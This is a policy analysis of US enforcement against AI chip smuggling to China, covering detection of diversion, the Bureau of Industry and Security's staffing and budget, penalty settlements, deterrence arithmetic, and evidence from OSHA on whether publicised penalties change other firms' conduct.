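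Epoch's list may count some purchases twice. The December indictment treats purchases for Megaspeed as part of the Super Micro scheme, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). In April, Epoch had treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case as separate companies with different suppliers. Super Micro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025, so the overlap may be small. If the overlap were complete, the diversion calculation above would give about 430,000 H100-equivalents instead of 600,000.

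### Interception, discovery, charges and punishment

"Detection" can refer to four different events. Officials may intercept chips before they reach China, discover a diversion afterwards, charge the people involved, or punish them, but only interception keeps the chips out of China.

Epoch's detection rate measures how often officials or journalists discover smuggling that succeeded. It includes chips sold by a broker whom a reporter knew only as "William", who has little to fear from the discovery. It leaves out attempts that officials stopped, so it understates how often officials notice smuggling of any kind.

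In Operation Gatekeeper, U.S. agents intercepted some smuggled AI chips, but others reached Hong Kong. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 over the $160 million scheme, which ran from October 2024 to May 2025. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that in November 2024 Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect chips, then sent them to Singapore with paperwork that called them "Computer Servers". They went on to Hong Kong without a licence. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped another shipment, of 32 chips, in Atlanta.

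The U.S. Department of Justice says the operation as a whole seized more than $50 million of chips. Epoch, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 of Hao Global's H100s as having reached China. At $25,000 each, the price Epoch's figures imply in the Singapore cases, those would be worth about $44 million. Officials may therefore have stopped roughly as much as got through, a far better result than in the other cases. But a prosecutor told reporters that Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", according to the South Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025), and more than $50 million in transfers linked to China paid for the scheme.

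A case from October 2026 came to light much more slowly. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest of Greg Lui, who owns a small technology company near Los Angeles (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Kovar identifies the company as EarthMade Computer and reports that the alleged smuggling took place in 2023 and 2024 (*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Prosecutors say Lui used false documents to send servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, and that two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. A shipping company that pays for servers, instead of charging to move them, is the kind of warning sign BIS asks sellers to notice.

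The EarthMade shipments are missing from Epoch's list because prosecutors charged Lui five months after Epoch published it. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, $300 million of servers would contain about 12,000 H100-equivalents. Adding them would raise the volume covered by US charges, excluding Super Micro, from 0.5% to about 2.3% of Epoch's median estimate. Prosecutors will probably bring more cases about smuggling in 2024 and 2025, so any detection rate calculated now for those years is likely to rise.

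| Case | When the conduct took place | Official action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | October 2024 to May 2025 | Arrest in May 2025 | 7 months from the first offence |
| Super Micro | Purchases in 2024 and 2025 | First charges in March 2026 | About 10 months from the $510 million of shipments |
| EarthMade | 2023 and 2024 | Indictment in September 2026 | 23 to 32 months from the Malaysian payments |

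How these investigations began is mostly unclear, except in the Megaspeed case, which the U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice credit to "proactive monitoring." *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the December indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

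Different countries can also reach different conclusions about the same company. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, but warned her and barred her from returning. American investigators need help from countries whose laws the suspects may not have broken.

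Punishment lags well behind charges. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counted eleven people charged and two guilty pleas by the end of November. In the Super Micro case, two of the four people now charged are fugitives and only the contractor has pleaded guilty. If his plea counts as punishment for the case, about a fifth of Epoch's total has been punished. If only prison sentences count, the share is at most 0.5%, because the court has not yet sentenced him. Even that assumes sentences in all the smaller cases on the list.

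### What trade records can reveal

Investigators can compare how many chips a company imported with how many are found at its sites. Epoch drew on Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000, more than a third of the imports, unaccounted for.

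A gap like this cannot show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, so Epoch allowed for the possibility that none had reached China. But investigators can see from the gap which company to question. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that diversion was hard for his company to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer", as Oreskovic reports. The Megaspeed count suggests that Nvidia can still find large discrepancies when it inspects an important buyer.

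National trade statistics are much less useful. Malaysian import figures can show that more servers are arriving, but Malaysia is also building data centres, so the increase could be legitimate. To detect diversion, an analyst would have to compare imports with the chips installed in the country, or at least with the electricity its data centres use. If the missing Megaspeed chips were running, they would need more than 60 megawatts, which would be hard to hide.

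Chinese import statistics depend on what importers declare. CNAS reports that smugglers used simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys, and customs officials who accept such a label will record those goods instead of chips. Chips that pass through Hong Kong may also be recorded as trade between Hong Kong and the mainland, with no sign of their origin. Chinese customs data may therefore show nothing unusual while thousands of chips are arriving.

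CNAS recommended that BIS require companies to report each export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. BIS could then make the Megaspeed comparison for any buyer without waiting for a journalist or asking Nvidia for its records. A smuggler could still file a false report, but inspectors could visit the supposed owner named in it.

### How many investigators BIS has

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has more suspected violations than it can investigate. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reported that each enforcement agent handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than agents at comparable agencies. These cover every controlled product, so it is unclear how many involve AI chips. But the backlog suggests that BIS notices some violations it never has time to prove. If so, extra staff would at first mainly turn existing leads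 into charges, and might do less to uncover unknown schemes.

BIS wants to expand quickly. In July its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" and asked for the following increase.

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

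The request would add 370 positions. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that these include 290 enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the agents would pay for themselves through fines. They could well do so, given the size of the Applied Materials penalty. But an agency that has to justify its budget with fines has a reason to pursue established companies that can pay, even when a shell company like Hao Global is moving the chips.

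GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's budget and workforce grew substantially between 2013 and 2024. Funded positions across the agency rose from 403 to 585, but BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that in March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, about a tenth of the agency's budget. For 2026, BIS asked for $303 million and Congress provided $235 million.

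Both chambers have since supported a large increase for 2027, but neither has completed the legislation. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill 32 to 28 in May, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). The bill would give BIS the full $450 million it requested, as House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* shows. The Senate committee's version would provide $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

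Until Congress passes a full-year bill, BIS depends on temporary funding, which generally holds agencies to the previous year's spending. The current measure expires on 11 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a proposal dated 8 December, would extend temporary funding until 19 March 2027. It includes full-year bills for some parts of the government, but not for the Commerce Department. If Congress adopts it and then approves the increase in March, BIS will have about six months of the fiscal year left to start recruiting for the 370 positions, and new agents will need training before they can take on cases.

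## Whether the penalties imposed exceed the gains

Even if Congress pays for the 370 new positions, the extra staff will take years to raise the chance of punishment. Until then, deterrence depends mostly on how penalties compare with what violators earn. Four BIS settlements since July 2025 give the clearest evidence, because BIS published the value of the goods in each case. None involved AI chips, so they show how BIS sets penalties but not what a seller of AI chips would pay. Applied Materials and Exyte supplied equipment for chip factories, Cadence supplied chip-design tools, and Bosch supplied sensors and software.

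### Four recent settlements

| Company | What it supplied, and to whom | Transaction value | BIS penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value | Reported itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking machines, to the chipmaker SMIC | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | None recorded |
| Cadence | Chip-design software and hardware, to a military university | $45.3 million | $95 million | 2.1 | No |
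| Bosch | Sensors and software, to Huawei | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 | Yes |
| Exyte | Factory parts, to SMIC | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 | Yes |

The two companies that reported themselves paid about half the transaction value, and the other two paid about twice that value. These amounts match the penalty guidelines that BIS revised in 2024. The guidelines set a base penalty of up to half the transaction value for an ordinary violation that a company reports itself, and up to the legal maximum for an egregious violation that it does not report.

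Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon wafers to change how they conduct electricity. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company sent SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, equipment for 54 implanters between March 2021 and June 2022, and tried to send equipment for two more. It had begun planning the route through Korea in spring 2020, when it expected restrictions on some customers. In September 2020 BIS told the company that it needed a licence to supply SMIC, and the next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. Managers feared that SMIC would buy from foreign competitors while BIS considered the licence applications.

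BIS accepted that Applied Materials' trade staff had misunderstood the law, but Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) describes the evidence as pointing to active evasion. Both accounts could be right about different people, since managers who stood to lose the sales had a strong reason to accept a convenient legal opinion. The Justice Department and the SEC closed their own inquiries without action. According to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer work for the company.

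Cadence's conduct was more plainly deliberate. The company admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary knowingly supplied, under another name, the National University of Defense Technology, which develops supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). According to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to avoid the university's name in English because the subject was "too sensitive", and staff involved in the sales earned commissions.

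Because the violations were knowing, prosecutors could also bring a criminal case. The law firm Paul Weiss breaks down the criminal penalty of about $117 million into a $72 million fine and the forfeiture of $45 million, the full value of the unlawful exports. With the BIS fine, the penalties total more than $210 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so Cadence owed a little over $140 million, about 3.1 times the value of the exports.

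Cadence's criminal fine was far above the $1 million per violation that export-control law allows, because a general federal statute lets courts fine an offender up to twice the gain from the offence. The Justice Department took 20% off the maximum, which implies a maximum of about $90 million, twice the value of the exports. A large company therefore risks a larger fine if convicted than the $1 million limit suggests.

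Bosch's case is unusually informative because the government published the company's profit. The Justice Department's *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), a letter declining to prosecute, puts Bosch's pre-tax profit from its unlicensed sales to Huawei at $11.4 million, about 16% of the sales' value. Bosch agreed to give up this profit and also to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $36.2 million. The Justice Department counted $7.8 million of the BIS payment towards the profit, leaving $3.6 million to pay. BIS then suspended about $3.6 million of its own penalty, according to its *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Giving up the profit therefore did not increase Bosch's total payment, which was still about $36.2 million, or 3.2 times the profit.

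Exyte, a German engineering company, was helping build a chip factory for SMIC in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* covers 884 items, mostly flowmeters and pressure transmitters, which Exyte's Chinese subsidiary arranged for local distributors to deliver. Such parts need no licence for most customers, and the subsidiary did not realise that American rules applied to a sale between two Chinese companies. Exyte was fined $1.5 million, when the maximum was more than $5 million, and Edwards attributes this to the company's self-disclosure.

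### How likely punishment must be

Becker's condition for deterrence is that the fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of punishment. BIS fines depend on transaction value, so it helps to express both sides in those terms. Suppose the seller's profit is a share m of the transaction value V, and the fine is k times V. The fine deters a risk-neutral seller only if:

k × V > (m × V) / p

The V cancels, which leaves:

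p > m / k

A seller with a 30% profit margin that expects the maximum fine (k = 2) stops selling only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 15%. If it expects a fine of half the transaction value (k = 0.5), that estimate must exceed 60%. The table repeats the calculation for sellers with different margins. The government calculated Bosch's margin, and the others are illustrative. The last column shows the ceiling that Keith Self's bill would introduce.

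| Seller | Profit as a share of value (m) | Fine of half the value | Fine of twice the value | Fine of four times the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | 10% | 20% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Bosch | 16% | 32% | 8% | 4% |
| Maker of specialised machinery | 30% | 60% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Broker reselling at 1.5 times cost | 33% | 67% | 17% | 8% |
| Broker reselling at twice cost | 50% | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
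| Chip designer | 70% | Cannot deter | 35% | 17.5% |

The maximum fine rises with the price of the goods, not the profit on them, so it works best on companies with thin margins. Server makers typically earn much less on each sale than chip designers do, so a 5% chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter them. This strengthens the case for aiming penalties at server makers. The maximum fine is a much weaker threat to a company like Nvidia, which keeps most of the price of each chip.

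Software sellers are also hard to deter, because supplying one more copy costs almost nothing. If Cadence's profit margin on its sales was 90%, its total bill of 3.1 times the value of those sales would have deterred it only if it had thought the chance of punishment was above 29%.

BIS has sometimes settled for much less than the maximum, even with very large companies. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which Supply Chain Dive describes as the highest penalty BIS has imposed. That was about 27% of the roughly $1.1 billion of drives Seagate had sold to Huawei without a licence. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A fine of twice the profit deters only if the chance of punishment exceeds 50%, so this penalty would have deterred Seagate only if it had thought its chance of being punished was close to 50% or higher.

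The figures for brokers are based on BIS valuing the shipment at the price the Chinese buyer paid. But smugglers falsify invoices, and investigators may be able to prove only the price the broker paid the supplier. A fine of twice the supplier's price would deter a broker who resells at 1.5 times cost only if the chance of punishment exceeded 25%, and one who resells at twice cost only if it exceeded 50%.

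These thresholds are high compared with the likely chance of punishment. Epoch assumed, with wide uncertainty, that officials or journalists discover about 25% of smuggled chips by volume. If two-fifths of those discoveries ended in a maximum fine, p would be 10%. That would deter the server maker in the table but not the machinery maker, the brokers or the chip designer. Raising the ceiling to four times the transaction value would also deter the machinery maker and the broker reselling at 1.5 times cost. If p were only 5%, deterring a seller with a 30% margin would take a fine of six times the transaction value, which neither present law nor the bill allows.

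A rough comparison of total gains and total penalties gives a similar result. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which would be worth about $16.5 billion at $25,000 each. If smugglers kept 20% of that, they earned $3.3 billion. Peters told Congress that his enforcement arm's work had produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution in fiscal year 2025, a total of about $278 million across all controlled products. Three years at that rate would bring in about a quarter of the smugglers' estimated gain, even if every dollar came from chip smuggling. The comparison may understate BIS's penalties because they arrive years after the offence, and a maximum fine over the $510 million of Super Micro servers would alone exceed that three-year total.

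Margins could also grow. On the day Peters testified, the subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). An AI company that cannot buy such chips legally may pay far more than the American price. As the resale price rises further above the broker's cost, m approaches 100%, and at 100% even a maximum fine deters only if the chance of punishment exceeds 50%.

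### Gains and losses that the fine leaves out

A company may gain more from a violation than the profit on the sale. At a 30% margin, Applied Materials would have earned about $38 million on the $126 million of equipment, and the fine was more than six times that profit. But the company was also trying to keep SMIC as a customer. BIS found that losing the implanter business would have cost it $112 million to $150 million in revenue a year, and that losing all of SMIC's business would have had a negative economic impact of more than $1 billion a year.

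If the Korean route preserved $1 billion of sales for one year, again at a 30% margin, the gain would be $300 million. That is more than the fine, so the company would have profited even if punishment had been certain. This probably overstates the gain, because Applied Materials could still sell SMIC some products lawfully and BIS was granting or considering licences for others. But fines tied to the value of the unlawful goods can be smaller than the gain when a company breaks the rules to protect a larger relationship.

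Losses other than the fine make deterrence easier. If g is the gain from a violation, F the fine and X the other losses from punishment, deterrence requires a probability of punishment p > g / (F + X). For a large company, most of X comes from losing the right to export.

Applied Materials earned $25.8 billion in revenue in fiscal year 2022, about 90% of it abroad. Three years of foreign sales at that rate would total about $70 billion. At a 30% margin, a three-year denial order that stopped all those sales would cost the company $21 billion in profit, or 83 times the fine. The real loss would be smaller, since some of its foreign-made products may fall outside American rules. Still, even a small chance of such an order could worry the board more than the fine did. However, a new violation would not by itself trigger the order under the settlement, which lets BIS activate it if the company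 fails to pay or to complete two audits on time.

For a broker, prison matters more than the fine. Suppose a broker buys chips for $10 million, resells them for $15 million and then owns $6 million, including the $5 million profit. The maximum fine is $30 million, but the government can collect only $6 million, so fines alone would deter the broker only if the chance of punishment exceeded 83%. If the broker also expects a five-year sentence and would pay $4 million to avoid each year of it, the total loss rises to $26 million, and a 19% chance of punishment is enough. Doubling the maximum fine would change neither percentage, because the broker could not pay it.

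Companies also pay for lawyers, internal investigations and better compliance. Bosch added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. At $150,000 each, they would cost almost $10 million a year, close to what Bosch earned in four years of unlawful sales. Not all of this is a penalty, because the staff also protect Bosch from future violations, but an executive at another company deciding whether to spend less on compliance would probably notice the expense.

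### Why officials want higher fines

According to Peters, a higher penalty ceiling is meant to make companies invest in compliance as well as to punish the guilty. He told Congress that violators exploit the agency's small staff by diverting more goods through more complicated networks. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said that before the current administration too many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business". The break-even table partly supports this complaint, since a company that expects to pay half the transaction value can often treat the fine as an ordinary expense.

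Fisher-Owens, a lawyer who advises exporters, gave a similar reading of the Applied Materials fine to Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company. He thought it reflected a belief that big companies pay little attention to small penalties, and he noted that BIS had deliberately mentioned the company's revenue in the settlement documents. Kharon also lists settlements of a little over $1.5 million each with Solventum, a health-care company, and Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian supplier to chip factories that had no formal export compliance policy. Given Coastal's size, its settlement may have hurt it more than the $252 million fine hurt Applied Materials.

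Besides doubling the multiple of the transaction value, Rep. Keith Self's bill, H.R. 5853, would raise the alternative fixed amount to $1.2 million. That would replace the 2018 law's original $300,000, which inflation adjustments have since raised to $374,474. Self's office promised "real, not symbolic, consequences" for violators.

Peters's comparison with the $1.2 million maximum for arms exports matters less for AI chips than it may seem. At $25,000 a chip, 12 H100s are worth $300,000, and four times that is $1.2 million. For any larger order, the multiple of the transaction value sets the maximum penalty.

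The fixed amount does matter when smugglers divide an order into small shipments to avoid attention. If each of 100 shipments contains four chips worth $100,000 in total, BIS can charge each shipment as a separate violation. The maximum penalty is then about $37 million today, compared with $20 million if the same chips were shipped together. Under the bill it would be $120 million. The fixed amount also applies to violations with little or no transaction value, such as failing to keep the records a licence requires.

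BIS's guidelines tie penalties for ordinary violations to the transaction value, not the legal maximum, so a higher maximum would not automatically raise every fine. Unless BIS rewrote the guidelines, Bosch would have paid the same $36 million under the new law. The bill would mainly affect egregious cases, such as deliberate smuggling by a company with enough assets to pay.

The bill applies only to violations committed after it becomes law, so BIS could not apply the higher ceiling to the Super Micro or Megaspeed shipments. The House committee approved the bill in April. Senators Kim and Kennedy introduced their version on 24 June, and the Senate referred it to committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026). In September, CSIS still described the legislation as pending.

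At the same session in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted 44 to 0 for a bill that would give the government ten years to bring an export case. The usual limit for federal civil penalties is five. A longer limit would make punishment more likely, but not larger, and would help most with smuggling that investigators discover late. The committee's package also included a bill to help companies comply, which passed 39 to 5. Such help would have done more than a larger fine to prevent Exyte's mistakes.

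### Discounts for companies that confess

The break-even calculation assumes that a violator who is caught pays the full fine. Bosch and Exyte paid about half the value of the goods because they reported themselves. A deliberate violator who plans to stay silent cannot count on that discount and still faces a fine of up to twice the transaction value. The discount matters to a company that has discovered a past violation and is deciding whether to tell BIS.

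If the company reports the violation, it pays half the transaction value for certain. If it stays silent and BIS treats the violation as egregious, it risks a fine of twice the value. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. If the maximum fine were four times the value, that threshold would fall to 12.5%, so a higher maximum could lead more companies to report violations even if BIS never imposed it.

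The incentive to report is weaker for an honest mistake. BIS's guidelines limit the starting penalty for an ordinary unreported violation to the value of the transaction, so reporting saves money only if the chance of being caught is above 50%. BIS tries to correct this by treating a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. A company also risks prosecution if it continues the sales after learning they are unlawful.

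Critics could object that Bosch received its discount despite ignoring warnings. Other companies had told Bosch several times that the rule might apply to its products. When its American compliance team asked for information, a senior manager at the sensor subsidiary deflected the request, according to Crowell & Moring. If a company can ignore warnings for four years, then confess and pay a total of only half the value of its sales, the discount may reduce its incentive to be careful.

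The Justice Department said in *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* that it declined to prosecute Bosch because the company disclosed the violations promptly, cooperated fully and improved its compliance programme. It also considered the BIS fine an adequate remedy. Criminal charges would have required proof of wilful conduct, and Bosch maintained that its staff had only made mistakes. The policy behind the decision dates from March 2026, so officials also had a reason to show other companies that it worked (Holland & Knight, 2026). The department left open the prosecution of individuals.

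Agencies have a separate reason to credit payments made to each other. Without crediting, a company would pay two agencies for the same conduct, and the total would depend partly on how many agencies took an interest. The drawback is that headline figures exaggerate what companies pay. Executives who read that Cadence faced $118 million in criminal penalties and $95 million in civil ones may not notice that the actual total was about a third less than the sum, and the exaggeration helps deterrence only as long as they don't.

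Settlements also spare BIS the risk of losing. Exyte gave up its right to a hearing and to challenge the penalty in court, as companies usually do when they settle. BIS gets a definite result and frees its agents for other cases. But courts then have few opportunities to decide what the rules mean, and future defendants can keep disputing their meaning.

### Delay and disputed rules

Applied Materials paid about four years after most of the unlawful shipments. If its managers gave each future year 10% less weight than the year before, a fine four years away would feel about a third smaller. To deter a seller with a 30% margin, the chance of punishment would then have to be about 23% instead of 15%. BIS penalised Cadence almost ten years after its first unlawful sale, and a fine that far away would lose about two-thirds of its weight. An executive who expects to have changed jobs by then may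 give it no weight.

Uncertain rules also weaken the threat of penalties, because a company with a plausible argument can hope to escape a fine or negotiate a smaller one. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries followed a year of doubt about whether the requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that officials disagreed over whether their policy had left a gap. BIS maintains that the requirement never lapsed, which exposes sellers to penalties for shipments they made during the confusion.

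If BIS brought such a case, the seller would argue that it had no fair warning, and the officials' disagreement would be evidence that helped its case. If a seller expected this defence to succeed half the time, its expected chance of punishment would halve. A machinery maker in the table that would otherwise be deterred by a 15% chance of being caught would then be deterred only if that chance were 30%.

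The Applied Materials settlement resolved some uncertainty by rejecting the company's legal test. But the law firm ArentFox Schiff argues that it also raises significant questions about how companies should treat products they assemble abroad from American components. BIS based its conclusion on the particular facts of the case: production had begun in the United States, nearly all the parts came from there, and the Korean process served a single customer. A company that bought half its parts in Korea would still not know whether the controls covered its products.

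The government has reasons to leave some room for judgement. If BIS set an exact threshold, companies could design their supply chains to fall just below it. Applied Materials had created a checklist for releasing shipments that its computer system would otherwise have blocked. But under a flexible rule, some companies will abandon lawful business while others risk breaking the rule.

### Penalties that the government withdrew

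The case of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, shows how severe a denial order can be and how hard it is to maintain. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to sending American goods to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, along with a suspended denial order. In April 2018 BIS activated the order after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

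President Trump then intervened, writing that too many Chinese jobs were at risk. He later pointed out that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies and that the United States and China were negotiating a wider trade deal. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior management, and accept a compliance team chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the order on 13 July. ZTE paid the $1 billion under a settlement with BIS alone, and the amount was more than three times Seagate's fine, so BIS must have left ZTE out when it called the Applied Materials fine its second-largest.

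ZTE lost three months of business, its leadership and $1 billion, and the government could argue that the denial order had secured a settlement that a fine alone would never have produced. But other large companies could also conclude that a president will not let a denial order destroy a business that matters to trade talks or to American suppliers. If a company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the government would keep an order in force, a threatened loss of $20 billion amounts to an expected loss of $2 billion, which for most companies would still exceed the fine. Smaller distributors have less reason to expect a rescue, so they probably find the threat more believable.

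The chipmaker TSMC presents a similar problem. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more because chips it had made for another customer were found in an AI processor sold by Huawei. Under the present ceiling, a fine of that size implies at least $500 million of unlawful sales. The case would be the largest test so far of whether BIS will impose a maximum fine over AI chips on a company that the American industry needs. Kessler did not include TSMC when he listed his agency's landmark cases for Congress in July 2026.

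The delay could be justified. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the government, and its customer may have deceived it, as customers can deceive server makers. But nearly every American designer of advanced chips relies on TSMC, and the government also wants it to build more factories in Arizona. Both interests give officials a reason to settle for less.

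### Chips that became legal

The government has also changed its policy on which chips can be sold to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mainly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. By July the government had said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. On the same day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, accusing the smugglers of exporting H100s and H200s.

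The change did not excuse smugglers who shipped H200s without a licence in 2024, and selling an H200 without one is still an offence. But a defence lawyer can now argue that a client should not spend years in prison for supplying a chip that the president has offered to sell to the same country. Brokers may therefore expect shorter sentences, and a company with a suspicious order may wonder whether the sale will be legal by the time anyone investigates.

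Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese developers would otherwise buy from Huawei, and that it was better to keep them dependent on American technology while American companies earned the revenue. Trump also emphasised jobs and the government's share of the proceeds. Lawful sales also make smuggling easier to deter, because a buyer who can get an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler extra. If lawful sales cut a broker's resale price from twice the cost to 1.2 times, profit falls from 50% of the price to about 17%, and the chance of punishment needed for the maximum fine to deter falls from 25% to about 8%. Smuggling does not become easier to deter for Blackwell and other stronger chips, which Chinese buyers still cannot obtain lawfully and for which they have the most reason to pay a premium.

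## Whether a publicised penalty changes other firms' conduct

BIS will never investigate most of the companies that handle AI chips, so a record fine is useful mainly if it changes what those companies do. Researchers have looked for this effect in workplace safety and water pollution, where regulators regularly collect data on firms they have not punished. BIS has no such data on chip sellers, so the same tests are much harder to run. Findings from other fields apply to chips only if chip sellers have similar reasons to respond to another firm's penalty.

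### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is as short of inspectors as BIS. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they oversee. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. David Michaels, who headed OSHA for most of the following eight years, called this "regulation by shaming".

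The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure how the press releases affected other employers. He compared workplaces near employers fined just above the cutoff with workplaces near employers fined just below it, looking at what inspectors found over the next three years at those in the same industry within 5 km. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably broken the rules about as badly as one fined $39,000, but OSHA was much more likely to issue a press release about the one fined $41,000. If the neighbours of the $41,000 case had fewer violations, the press release was the likely cause, because little else differed. Comparing the neighbours of all publicised workplaces with everyone else would not have isolated this effect, because OSHA publicised the worst offenders, and bad employers may cluster in the same places.

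In Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, inspectors found an average of 2.36 violations per visit near workplaces with fines just below the cutoff for a press release, and 0.45 fewer near those just above it. Regional offices did not follow the cutoff strictly, so crossing it raised the chance of a release by only 26 percentage points, and the 0.45 gap understates the effect of a release. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives that effect, about 1.7 fewer violations, or 73% of 2.36. The division also multiplies any error in the 0.45 by almost four, so the 73% is less precise than it looks.

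Several checks support the method. OSHA never announced the $40,000 cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain for a fine just below it, and Johnson found no unusual number of fines there. When he repeated the analysis with arbitrary cutoffs, the effect disappeared. OSHA's offices in New England and the Southeast had used the same cutoff before 2009, and for those earlier years he found an effect in those regions but not elsewhere.

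The effect shrank with distance but persisted up to 50 km away. Workplaces in other industries did not improve at any distance. The improvement lasted for all three years that Johnson tracked. Areas around workplaces just above the cutoff also had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital.

Johnson's best-known result is that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), an article in a trade magazine, gives his assumptions. In the three years after a typical release, inspectors visit about 311 other workplaces in the same industry within 50 km and find about 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%. With these rounded figures, one release equals the effect of 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about 194,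 inspections. The unrounded figures presumably give 210. Johnson's 2017 draft gave "at least 40" because he counted only workplaces within 5 km.

The comparison favours the press release because it counts the release's effect on neighbouring workplaces but only an inspection's effect on the inspected workplace, although news of an inspection may spread too. OSHA also had to inspect a workplace and find serious violations before it had anything to publicise. Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many variables affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with fewer injuries. Johnson's method largely addresses this objection, since other influences should be about equal on both sides of the cutoff.

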